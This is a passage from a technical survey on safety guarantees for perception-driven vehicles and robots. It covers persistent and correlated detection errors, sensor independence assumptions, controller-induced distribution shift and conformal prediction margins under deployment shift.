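| Shield and true error rates | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
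|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates, random rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Intervals, random rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Point estimates, harmful rates | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |
| Intervals, harmful rates | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |

The intervals reduced failures by about 10 percentage points in both cases. But with the harmful rates, the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs safely than with point estimates.

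The formal guarantee is weak even when the intervals are right. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is the threshold raised to the power of the number of steps, so the highest threshold tested, 95%, guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. Limiting the risk to 1 in 100,000 over 20 steps would require a threshold of 99.99995%, at which the shield would probably block almost every action.

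## What happens when errors persist or strike several sensors at once

Even an exact miss rate doesn't determine the risk, because the same rate can come from many short lapses or from a few long ones. Suppose the braking car's network misses the obstacle in exactly 10% of frames, but after each miss it misses the next frame with probability 0.8. The probability of five misses in a row is then

$$0.1 \times 0.8^4 = 0.041$$

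or 4,096 in 100,000, about 4,100 times the baseline. The average stays at 10% because runs of misses start less often, about once in 50 frames instead of once in 11. But a run lasts five frames on average instead of 1.1.

Much weaker persistence also matters. In each row below, the network misses 10% of frames overall.

| Probability of a miss after a miss | Risk over five frames, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
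| 0.1 (independent misses) | 1 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 4,096 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

Extra frames also help less when misses persist. With independent misses, each additional frame cuts the risk by 90%, but if a miss has a 0.8 probability of repeating, each one cuts it by only 20%. The car would then need 43 frames instead of five to bring the risk back to 1 in 100,000. At 20 metres per second and ten frames per second, it would travel 86 metres in that time.

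Persistence raises the risk only in systems where a later detection can make up for an earlier miss. If one miss in any of the five frames caused a crash, the risk would be 41% with independent misses and only 18% with persistent ones, because persistent misses would be concentrated in fewer approaches.

### Why misses come in runs

A network that misses an obstacle in one image will probably miss it in the next, because the two images are nearly the same. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue for this reason that errors at nearby time steps are highly correlated. An error tends to last as long as its cause. Glare lasts until the angle to the sun changes, and a parked truck hides whatever is behind it until the car has moved far enough for a clear view. An unfamiliar object may stay unfamiliar for the whole approach. Ferreira,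 Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, list further causes that can easily outlast five frames, such as fog, a defective sensor, an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images came from summer.

Motro and Ghosh show an example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. Their lidar detector had been detecting a distant black car, missed it for three time steps and then detected it again. They suspect the misses were due to the car's distance and its black surface, which absorbs laser pulses.

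False detections persist too. In another KITTI scene, the same detector repeatedly reported a cluster of objects such as a bicycle, a signpost and barrier poles as a vehicle. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a false object that a tracker kept about 25 metres ahead of a moving car for 19 seconds.

### Which guarantees assume fresh errors

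A Markov model with a fixed confusion matrix draws a new error at every step, regardless of what happened in the previous step. The TaxiNet analysis and the interval model of Cleaveland and colleagues both work this way.

Widening the confidence intervals is a poor remedy. If errors are drawn independently in each frame, the risk reaches 4.1% only when the miss rate is about 53%, since $0.53^5$ is about 0.041. No reasonable confidence interval around a measured 10% extends that far, and more data would only narrow the interval.

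Persistence also makes the confidence intervals themselves too narrow. If $\lambda$ is the difference between the miss rate after a miss and the miss rate after a detection, then a long recording of $n$ successive frames measures the average rate about as well as

$$n \times \frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

independent frames. In the example, the miss rate after a detection is 0.022, so $\lambda$ is 0.778 and 5,000 successive frames are worth about 625 independent ones. The correct interval is 2.8 times as wide as the usual formula suggests.

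Perception contracts and whole-run conformal scores avoid this problem because neither assumes that errors are drawn afresh at every step. For example, the braking car's simple contract bounds the risk at 10%, and that bound still holds when the true risk is 4.1%.

The runs used to compute a conformal score must still cover varied conditions. A hundred approaches recorded on one sunny afternoon may all share the same glare, which would make them much less informative than a hundred recorded on different days.

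A team can detect persistence this strong quickly by examining whole approaches. Among 100 independent approaches, about four would contain five misses in a row, and the chance that none would is 1.5%. Sorting the same frames into a confusion matrix would lose this information.

### Adding a memory state

Engineers can repair a Markov model by including the previous result in the state. Piazzoni and colleagues do this in their perception error model, which records whether the system detected each object in the previous step. They estimate the chance of a repeated miss by counting:

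$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{previous miss}) = \frac{\text{misses that follow a miss}}{\text{all observations that follow a miss}}$$

For the braking car, the state "three left" becomes "three left, last frame missed", and its transition to "two left" has probability 0.8 instead of 0.1. A model checker can then compute the 4.1% risk the same way as before.

The repair needs more states and more data. Of 5,000 frames with a 10% miss rate, only about 500 show what happens after a miss. An estimate from those 500 would put the repeat probability between about 76% and 84%. The risk would then be between 3.4% and 4.9%, even if the 10% miss rate were known exactly. The frames must also be in sequence, because there are no transitions to count in a set of randomly placed images, such as the taxiway images Scarbro and colleagues used for their shield.

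An error model with one frame of memory may not be enough. Suppose the network never detects 5% of obstacles, because of their appearance, and misses the others independently in 5.3% of frames. The overall miss rate is again 10%, and a miss follows a miss with probability 0.53. A model with one frame of memory would give a risk of 0.8%, but the true risk is 5%, and additional frames would hardly reduce it. In this case the model needs a state that represents the type of obstacle and stays fixed for the whole approach.

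Motro and Ghosh use a hidden state of this kind. Each object is either "detectable" or not and can switch between the two over time, and the tracker infers which is more likely. If the tracker treats misses as independent with a rate of 5%, three in a row lower its estimated probability that the vanished black car exists from 99.9% to 11%. With the hidden state, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

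Tests of the method on ten KITTI scenes used a standard score that penalises misses, false detections and confused identities. The hidden state raised the score from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. Allowing for persistent false detections raised it more, from 81.4 to 86.6 with the strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with the simpler one.

Some models go further and make the error last for a whole situation. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a car may overlook a hazard when it enters a hazardous state, so the model draws the error once per situation instead of once per frame. For the braking car, a single draw with a 10% miss rate would give a 10% risk. Drawing once per situation is a cautious choice when nobody has measured how long errors last.

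### Persistence in real and simulated detectors

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* simulates a car, controlled by the open-source driving software Apollo, following another vehicle to a red light. A two-state Markov chain switched the other vehicle between detected and undetected, and the average time in each state was up to 10 seconds. Raising the detection rate increased the share of runs without a collision only until the rate reached about 75%. Above that, more frequent detection made no difference, but shorter gaps in detection still did. With short enough gaps, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

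In the same study, however, frequent interruptions were dangerous even if brief when a pedestrian walked into the car's path. After each one, Apollo could treat the pedestrian as a new object and lose its estimate of their speed. As the chance of losing track approached 50% per frame, Apollo failed to predict that the paths would cross and didn't brake. A memory state in the error model is therefore not enough if the controller model leaves out the controller's own memory.

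In another simulation, reported in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, or four frames at ten frames per second. This short lapse led to collisions in 27.3% of highway runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected and braked late. The experimenters caused the lapses deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often they occur naturally.

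Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. They fitted separate transition probabilities for each combination of direction, distance and degree of occlusion. Many combinations had little data, so they smoothed the estimates towards those of neighbouring zones. They published maps of the detection rates but did not publish the transition probabilities, which would show how persistent Apollo's misses were.

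The labels in nuScenes are also half a second apart, which makes misses look less persistent than they are from frame to frame. If a detector running at ten frames per second has a 0.8 probability of repeating a miss in the next frame, the probability of a miss half a second later is only 0.36. An engineer who mistook 0.36 for the frame-to-frame probability would compute a risk of about 160 in 100,000 for the braking car, instead of the correct 4,096.

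Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, provide indirect evidence from the same recordings. They trained a monitor to predict, from a lidar detector's internal activity, whether the detector was missing a road user in the area ahead. The monitor's score is the probability that it ranks a frame with a miss above a frame without one, so guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.692 for the current frame and 0.687 for a frame 1.5 seconds later. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that persistent errors may contribute to this result. Alternatively, the monitor may recognise crowded scenes, which last for several seconds and where misses are more likely.

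None of these works reports how often a real detector misses an object again after missing it once. The 0.8 in the braking example is therefore only illustrative, but a team with labelled sequential recordings could replace it with a measured value.

### The case for multiplying sensor failure rates

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, accept that any sensing system will fail with some small probability. They argue that redundant, independent systems can make this probability tiny without an impossible amount of testing.

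Suppose one complete perception system uses cameras and another uses radar and lidar, and each fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a single system fails in no more than one hour out of 10,000 takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. Testing the combined rate directly would take about 300 million hours.

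The argument is plausible because the sensors work on different physical principles. Black paint that absorbs a laser pulse does not necessarily hide a car from a camera, and darkness that keeps a camera from seeing does not affect radar. But some causes affect several sensors at once. A truck can block the view of both a camera and a lidar, and heavy snow can degrade both.

A common cause can make joint failures far more frequent even if neither system influences the other. Suppose both systems fail only in heavy snow, which falls in 1% of hours. To average one failure in 10,000 hours, each must fail in 1% of the snowy hours. If their failures are independent within those hours, both fail with probability

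$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or once in a million hours, 100 times as often as the multiplication predicted. Calculating the risk separately for snow and clear weather would correct this particular error, but only if the engineers had thought of snow.

Testing cannot easily establish independence either. To justify the multiplication, a team must show that the radar-lidar system fails in at most one of every 10,000 hours in which the camera system fails. That requires about 30,000 camera failures without a joint failure, which again takes 300 million hours, so the team saves test time only by assuming independence.

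### Separately written programs

Software engineers made the same assumption of independence about N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random inputs.

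Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The dependence varied greatly between pairs of programs. Many pairs never failed together, but one program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed on all of those inputs. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on the same input less than once in a million tests. Someone who chose this pair would have gained almost nothing from the second program.

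The common failures came from the programmers' mistakes rather than an ambiguous specification. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

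Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one small application, and that N-version programming may still improve reliability, though by less than it would if versions failed independently. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misstated what the experiment involved. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. The question is topical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, language models have made additional versions cheap to produce.

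A camera and a radar differ more than two student programs do, so the tenfold excess does not apply to vehicles. The explanation for it may still apply, because two networks trained on the same recordings lack examples of the same rare objects, whichever sensors they use.

### Combining sensors in a vehicle

Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that the car responds whenever either sensor detects the obstacle, which real fusion software does not always do. Piazzoni and colleagues compared Apollo's detection rates with a front camera alone, with lidar alone, and with camera, lidar and radar together. Straight ahead, the rate fell most slowly with distance for the camera alone. The combined system did better than lidar beyond 30 metres but made only partial use of the camera at longer distances. A system that accepted every detection from either sensor would have done at least as well as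 the camera.

A tracker that accepts every detection also accepts the false detections of both sensors. Motro and Ghosh found that this can cancel the benefit of a second sensor. A tracker that used only a camera scored 42.6. Adding a sparse lidar lowered the score to 33.4, because the tracker often matched lidar returns from other objects to vehicles the camera had detected. When they allowed for persistent false detections, the camera and lidar together scored 46.5.

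Piazzoni and colleagues do not report how often the camera and the lidar missed the same object at the same time, and a calculation for two sensors needs that figure. It is easy to measure when errors are frequent. If each sensor misses an object in 500 of 5,000 independent frames, we would expect about 50 joint misses if the two sensors erred independently, and a count of 200 would clearly show that they do not.

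For the braking car, the team should count failures per approach rather than per frame, so that the estimate covers dependence over time as well as between sensors. Suppose each sensor has the persistent errors of the earlier example and misses all five frames in 4.1% of approaches. If the sensors fail independently, adding a second sensor reduces the risk that all five frames are missed to 168 in 100,000 approaches. If the second sensor fails in 40% of the approaches in which the first one fails, the risk is 1,638 in 100,000.

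## When the controller changes what the perception system sees

Failure rates counted over whole approaches account for persistent errors and shared causes, but they are measured with one controller. A different controller takes the car through other positions and speeds, so the network receives different images. This is loop-induced shift, a distribution shift that a system causes when its own actions change the states it visits or the behaviour of others. It can occur even if the streets, the weather and the network stay the same.

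### How a safety margin can undermine itself

Suppose a car steers around parked vehicles, and its network estimates how far each one sticks out into the road. The estimate is off by more than half a metre in 5% of frames that show the vehicle from almost directly behind, and in 25% of frames that show it at an angle. A quarter of the calibration frames show it at an angle, so the share of errors above half a metre is

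$$0.75 \times 5\% + 0.25 \times 25\% = 10\%$$

and half a metre is a margin with 90% coverage. The engineers now make the car leave an extra half metre of space. From further out, it sees the vehicles at an angle more often, say in 40% of frames. The share of errors above half a metre rises to 13%, and coverage falls to 87%. Recalibrating on the new runs would give a wider margin, which would send the car further out again.

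The old and new frames are not exchangeable, because angled views are more likely among the new ones. *Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) describes this circularity for perception systems. It compares the problem to a known one in imitation learning, where a program trained on an expert's actions drifts into situations the expert never met.

A confusion matrix with separate rows for the two kinds of view offers some protection. The rates of 5% and 25% stay correct, and the Markov chain determines how often each view occurs under the new controller. This protection covers only the variables in the modelled state. For the braking car, a model based on distance alone leaves out any effect of speed or of the car's nose dipping as it brakes.

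Some methods assume the shift is negligible. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which presents a method for controlling robots from camera images, assumes that errors under the final controller are exchangeable with the calibration errors. To support this assumption, the method calibrates on randomised runs with varied starting points and goals, and keeps the planner in a region that contains most of the calibration data. These measures should reduce the shift, but they don't restore exchangeability, because the planner can still visit some parts of the region more often than the calibration runs did.

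### Calibrating on whole rooms

Mei and colleagues avoid the circle by treating a whole room as one calibration case. In their main example, a four-legged robot has to cross a room with chairs in it. A pre-trained network draws boxes around the obstacles in the robot's depth images, and the planner treats the space inside the boxes as occupied. Because the boxes may be too small or in the wrong place, the method extends each one by $q$ metres on every side. A room's score is the smallest extension that works from every viewing state:

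$$U_i = \min\{\,q : O_i(s) \subseteq B_i(s,q) \text{ for every } s \in S\,\}$$

Here $S$ is a fixed set of sampled states, $O_i(s)$ is the occupied space visible from state $s$ in room $i$, and $B_i(s,q)$ is the space inside the extended boxes.

The robot's route cannot affect this score, because the score is the worst error over all states in $S$. The controller also doesn't affect which room the robot has to cross. The scores of the calibration rooms and a new room are therefore exchangeable under any controller, and the usual ranking argument gives a valid margin.

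Mei and colleagues calibrated on 400 simulated rooms, each 8 metres by 8 metres with one to five chairs, and accepted a risk of 15%. They wanted 99% confidence that calibrating on this particular set of rooms would keep the risk within 15%. The binomial calculation therefore required roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, which gave a margin of 0.75 metres. Their theorem gives a probability of at least 85% that, in a new room, the extended boxes contain every visible obstacle from every state in $S$. If the planner keeps the robot within space known to be free and allows for its momentum, the risk of a collision is at most 15%.

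Boxes extended by 0.75 metres on each side would block many routes. But the guarantee covers all the views of a room at once, so the robot can treat a spot as free once one view places it outside the boxes. The region marked as occupied therefore shrinks as the robot moves. A guarantee for single frames would not justify clearing spots this way, because each additional view would add its own chance of error.

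In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions. Mei and colleagues also measured the share of runs in which the space marked as free overlapped a chair at any moment, and it stayed below the accepted risk at every level they tested. They compared this with conformal prediction that bounds the error rate averaged over rooms and states, which required a margin of 0.05 metres. With that margin, the share of runs with an overlap exceeded the accepted risk at every level.

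Loop-induced shift explains only part of this difference. Even if the robot visits states as often as they appear in the calibration data, a 15% error rate averaged over states can leave far more than 15% of runs with at least one error. If each run had ten independent views, each with a 15% chance of error, about 80% of runs would contain an error.

Another experiment changed only the planner, giving ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal. The share of runs with an overlap rose from 54% to 64% with the average-based margin and from 0% to 2% with the worst-case margin, but with 100 rooms per setting, both increases could be due to chance. The collision rate with the average-based margin fell from 14% to 2%, so a change of planner can make accidents rarer without making perception errors rarer.

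Mei and colleagues then tested a real robot with the margin they had computed in simulation. Across 30 arrangements of chairs, at an average of 0.4 metres per second, the robot stayed safe in 90% of runs with this margin and in half with the average-based margin. At 1.5 metres per second, it collided in three of 15 runs, compared with ten of 15 with the average-based margin. Three in 15 is 20%, which is above the accepted 15%, but if the true risk were 15%, there would still be about a 40% chance of three or more collisions.

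The worst-case score can make the robot too cautious. With randomly rotated chairs and more sampled states, the margin for the boxes grew to 1.10 metres, and the robot could get stuck. A second network, which predicts occupied points in space instead of boxes, fitted the chairs more closely. Calibrated on 300 rooms, it raised the rate of reaching the goal by at least 40% and kept collisions within the guaranteed limit.

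The proof still assumes that the calibration rooms represent the rooms the robot will enter and that the obstacles stand still. It also covers only the sampled states, so it does not strictly apply to an image taken between two of them. For the faster runs, Mei and colleagues kept the sampled positions and raised the speeds, which is sound if speed does not affect the images.

To show with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000, an engineer would also need about 460,000 rooms, each labelled and checked from every state in $S$.

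### When others react to the controller

Checking every viewing position does not help if the obstacles are people who respond to the robot. Unlike a chair, a pedestrian may stop, hurry or step aside depending on which way the robot goes. Researchers have studied this kind of circular dependence mainly for predictions of where others will move, and much less for errors in sensing where they are now.

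Let $T(r)$ be the margin a controller needs when it uses a margin of $r$. The guarantee holds if $r$ is at least $T(r)$. Suppose $T(r) = 1 + 0.5r$, in metres. A controller with no margin needs 1 metre. Once it is recalibrated to use 1 metre, others behave differently and it needs 1.5 metres. Further recalibration raises the requirement to 1.75 metres and so on towards 2 metres, where the margin in use equals the margin required. Any margin below 2 metres is too small. If each extra metre of margin increased the requirement by more than a metre, repeated recalibration would never produce a large enough margin.

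Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate in this way. In each round, they run the current controller, collect new runs, compute new margins and move most of the way towards them. They model the process as a map from one distribution of runs to the next, and show that it converges to a single stable distribution if

$$L_{\text{MPC}} \times L_{\text{CP}} < 1$$

The first factor limits how far everyone's paths shift when the margin changes, and the second limits how far the margin shifts when the paths change. Binny and Dixit argue that the second factor is at most 1 under mild conditions. Such conditions are necessary because a small change in the errors can make a percentile jump. If the error is 1 metre in 90% of runs and 5 metres in the other 10%, raising it from 1 metre to 5 in a further 1% of runs increases the average error by only 0.04 metres but raises the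 90% margin from 1 metre to 5.

The first factor is the limit on how strongly others may respond. Binny and Dixit do not measure this limit, but they justify it for controllers whose plans change smoothly with the margin. A vehicle that passes on the left at one margin and on the right at a slightly larger one would violate the limit.

The experiments simulated vehicles crossing each other's paths. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used margins, and the accepted error rate was 15%. In the three-vehicle test, all of them used margins, and the accepted rate was 10%. Calibrating once used 1,000 runs, and recalibrating used four rounds of 250 runs each. The last version also retrained the prediction network in each round.

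| | Errors beyond the margin | Runs with a collision | Goal reached safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no margin | – | 43% | 57% |
| Two vehicles, calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three vehicles, no margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three vehicles, calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
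| Three vehicles, recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles, recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

With two vehicles, the calibration set margins so wide that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, but with three, the same calibration's margins failed four times as often as intended. An engineer therefore can't assume that ignoring reactions will always make the margins too wide or always make them too narrow.

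The guarantee applies only at the stable point. In the second round of the two-vehicle test, 16.6% of errors exceeded the margin and 6.5% of runs ended in a collision. With three vehicles and no retraining, the margins settled enough to meet the stopping rule after four rounds, but they began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

### Paying for the shift in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, keep the guarantee in every round by adding an allowance for the reaction before they deploy the new controller. If $r_j$ is the current margin and $q_j$ is the margin that the latest data call for, the next margin must satisfy

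$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j|$$

The constant $\kappa$ limits how many metres other agents' paths can shift for each metre of change in the margin. When the data call for a smaller margin than the current one, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}$$

In the example with $T(r) = 1 + 0.5r$, $\kappa$ is 0.5. A controller that starts with a margin of 4 metres needs 3 metres. The rule reduces its margin to 3.33 metres, for which it needs 2.67, and then to 2.89 metres, for which it needs 2.44. The margin approaches 2 metres from above and is large enough at every step.

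The method requires a safe initial margin and a valid $\kappa$. This simple update works for $\kappa$ below 1, but the proof that the margins converge requires $\kappa$ below 1/3. A valid bound is hard to obtain for long runs, because if a difference between two paths can grow by 10% at each step, it can grow more than a hundredfold over 50 steps. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the constants from data instead, though this lowers confidence in the guarantee.

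Abrupt decisions are a more basic difficulty, because the proof assumes that a small change in the car's plan causes only a small change in a pedestrian's path. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but waits for a slightly faster one violates this assumption, and a $\kappa$ large enough to cover the switch would make the method useless.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian who moved smoothly away from it, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian stayed within it in at least the intended 90% of runs. Recalibration without the allowance had coverage near zero in the early rounds and recovered later. Fixed margins of about 0.54 metres had coverage near zero. In a second test, a drone flew among five others, and the margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1. The drone avoided every collision under all the methods, including those that ignored the shift, probably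 because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to changes in the margin. The drone test also used a $\kappa$ of 0.6, for which convergence is unproven.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends this approach to teams of robots that compute their margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Each mission counts as one calibration case, so the method allows errors within a team to depend on each other. It again assumes a known limit on how much the errors can grow per unit of change in the margins, and a safe initial margin to fall back on.

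They derived the limit for drones that carry a load together, using known bounds on the forces involved. The limit was 0.11 for light drones, whose final margins held in 99.9% of simulated missions, and 0.32 for heavy drones, whose final margins held in 96.1%. The target was 90%. For robots moving in formation around obstacles, they used limits of about 10 without deriving them. A limit that high slows progress. If only one margin changes, each update can close at most $1/(1+\kappa)$, or about 9%, of the gap between the current margin and the one calculated from the data. The margins still shrank, and their coverage stayed above 90%. Without the allowance, coverage fell below the target and more robots collided.

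In their third test, ground robots with lidar and drones with cameras jointly estimate the position of a moving target, and the margin changes how much weight the estimator gives to each measurement. The robots follow fixed routes, so the margin affects the estimates but not what the sensors measure. Coverage again stayed above 90%, but the limits on the reaction were again assumed.

Loop-induced shift can occur without other agents. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of allowance to errors in a learned model of a machine's own dynamics. The controller uses a bound on those errors, the bound changes the machine's path, and the model may be less accurate along the new path. An error bound for a camera network would raise the same problem.

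### Reachable states in perception contracts

Perception contracts have a similar circular dependency. Engineers must test conformance in the states the system can reach, but those states depend on the estimates that the contract permits. To get around this, they can start with a rough bound on the reachable states and check the bound afterwards.

Suppose engineers guess that a car will stay within 1.2 metres of the lane centre, and the network meets its contract at every position in that range. They then calculate how far the car could get from the centre under any sequence of estimates the contract permits, and find that the maximum is 0.8 metres. If the car starts inside the range, this confirms the guess, by the same induction over time steps that proves a contract safe. If the maximum had been 1.5 metres, the engineers would have had to test a wider range or tighten the contract, with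 no assurance that either would work.

The argument works because a statement about every position in a range also holds for any part of that range, no matter how often the car goes there. Mei and colleagues use the same property when they take the worst error over all viewing states. Their guarantee is probabilistic only over which room the robot enters.

For a real network, though, engineers can measure only the fraction of estimates that conform, and that fraction depends on where the car goes. If all the violations occur in 1% of the tested positions, conformance is 99% in the test but could be close to zero under a controller that keeps the car in those positions. Mei and colleagues make this criticism of Sun and colleagues' drone-landing contract, which relies on a predefined distribution of states.

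The shift can also be favourable. In Li and colleagues' simulated landings, estimates conformed more often in flight than on the randomly drawn samples, perhaps partly because the controller kept the aircraft near its intended path.

The violation rate measured in the test would still bound the rate in operation if there were a limit on how much more often the controller visits any set of states than the test did. If that limit is 20 times, a violation rate of 1% in the test can become at most 20% in operation. To keep the rate in operation below 1 in 100,000, engineers would have to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 2 million in the test, which takes about 6 million independent samples without a violation.

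## When the deployment environment differs from the data

A car can also receive different images because its surroundings have changed. A team that collects data in summer and deploys the car in winter faces a distribution shift even if the controller, the network and the streets stay the same. How much of the guarantee survives depends on the size of the shift.

### The additive loss

Suppose a new error exceeds the conformal margin $q$ with probability at most $\alpha$, provided it comes from the same distribution as the calibration errors. In deployment, the errors come from a distribution at total variation distance $d$ from that one. No event's probability can differ by more than $d$ between the two, and exceeding $q$ is an event, so

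$$\Pr_{\text{deployment}}(s > q) \le \alpha + d$$

The same argument applies to a computed system risk if $d$ is the distance between the distributions of whole runs.

The worst case is realistic. Suppose 1% of drives take place in fog, the data contain no fog, and every error in fog exceeds the margin. The distance between the data and deployment distributions is then 0.01, and a 10% risk of exceeding the margin rises to 0.99 × 10% + 1% = 10.9%.

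The loss is added to the risk, so it matters most when the risk is small. The last column of this table shows the effect of a different limit, under which no kind of error is more than twice as common in deployment as in the data.

| Risk in the data | Highest risk at distance 0.01 | Highest risk if nothing is more than twice as common |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,001 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |

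For rare failures, a limit on the ratio of a condition's probability in deployment to its probability in the data preserves far more of the guarantee. But such a limit rules out new conditions. If the data contained no fog, for example, the limit requires the probability of fog in deployment to be zero too, because any multiple of zero is zero.

The distance also has to be measured over whatever the guarantee covers. If fog lasts throughout 1% of drives, the distance over whole drives is 0.01. If each of a drive's 100 frames has an independent 1% chance of a new kind of glare, that distance is 0.63.

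Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that holds however the cases depend on each other. For independent cases, it allows a loss of up to $2d$, twice as much as the simple argument, because each calibration case may come from a different distribution.

Barber and colleagues stress that the relevant distance is between the errors, not the images. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the distance between errors never exceeds the distance between images. Winter images may all contain snow, which puts them at a distance of nearly 1 from summer images, but a network that ignores snow would make the same errors in both seasons. Barber and colleagues also note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will make coverage too low or too high.

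One proposal for gradual drift is to give recent cases more weight. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. The weights reduce the effective amount of data. If each case counts 1% less than the next newer one, even an unlimited history counts as only 99 cases, so no finite margin exists for an accepted risk below 1%. The method also needs a steady supply of new labelled cases, which a car on the road does not normally produce.

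### Reweighting the calibration data

An engineer who knows how the mix of situations has changed can correct for it. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{deployment}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

which is how many times more common the input $x$ is in deployment than in the data. The margin is the smallest $q$ for which

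$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})} \ge 1-\alpha$$

When the weights are equal, the margin is the ordinary conformal margin. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the margin can also shrink if the shift makes easy inputs more common.

Suppose distance errors exceed 2 metres in 5% of daytime frames and 55% of night-time frames. If 100 of the 1,000 calibration frames were taken at night, 2 metres is roughly a 90% margin. In deployment, half of the frames are taken at night, so each night-time calibration frame gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each daytime frame a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. With these weights, the share of errors above 2 metres is 30%, which is the true share in deployment. The method raises the margin until only about 10% of the weighted errors exceed it.

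The correction reduces the effective sample size. Weighting also makes coverage more variable from one calibration set to the next, according to *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024), which describes a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size. The 1,000 frames in the example are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones under that rule. The correction also raises the smallest risk for which a night-time frame can have a finite margin, from about 0.1% to 0.5%. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that a reweighted margin can also carry a guarantee for the particular calibration set in hand, if the engineer aims for higher coverage than required.

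The engineer must know the likelihood ratio, which is easy to calculate for a change in the share of night driving but hard to calculate for images with millions of pixels. The engineer can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish calibration images from deployment images. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, an image with an estimated 80% probability of coming from deployment gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) presents a method that avoids estimating the ratio directly, and reports better results than existing methods on high-dimensional data sets.

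Reweighting also requires the relation between inputs and true values to stay the same. If the camera's mounting slips by a degree, the same image corresponds to a different distance, and no weighting of old images can correct for that. Reweighting also cannot help with conditions missing from the data, such as snow, because there are no images of them to give more weight to.

### Widening the margin for every nearby distribution

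Robust conformal prediction doesn't require the engineer to know how the distribution changed, only a limit on how far. That limit is the radius $\varepsilon$, and the margin must then work for every distribution within it. If the radius refers to total variation distance, the general formula reduces to taking the calibration error at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\varepsilon) \rceil$$

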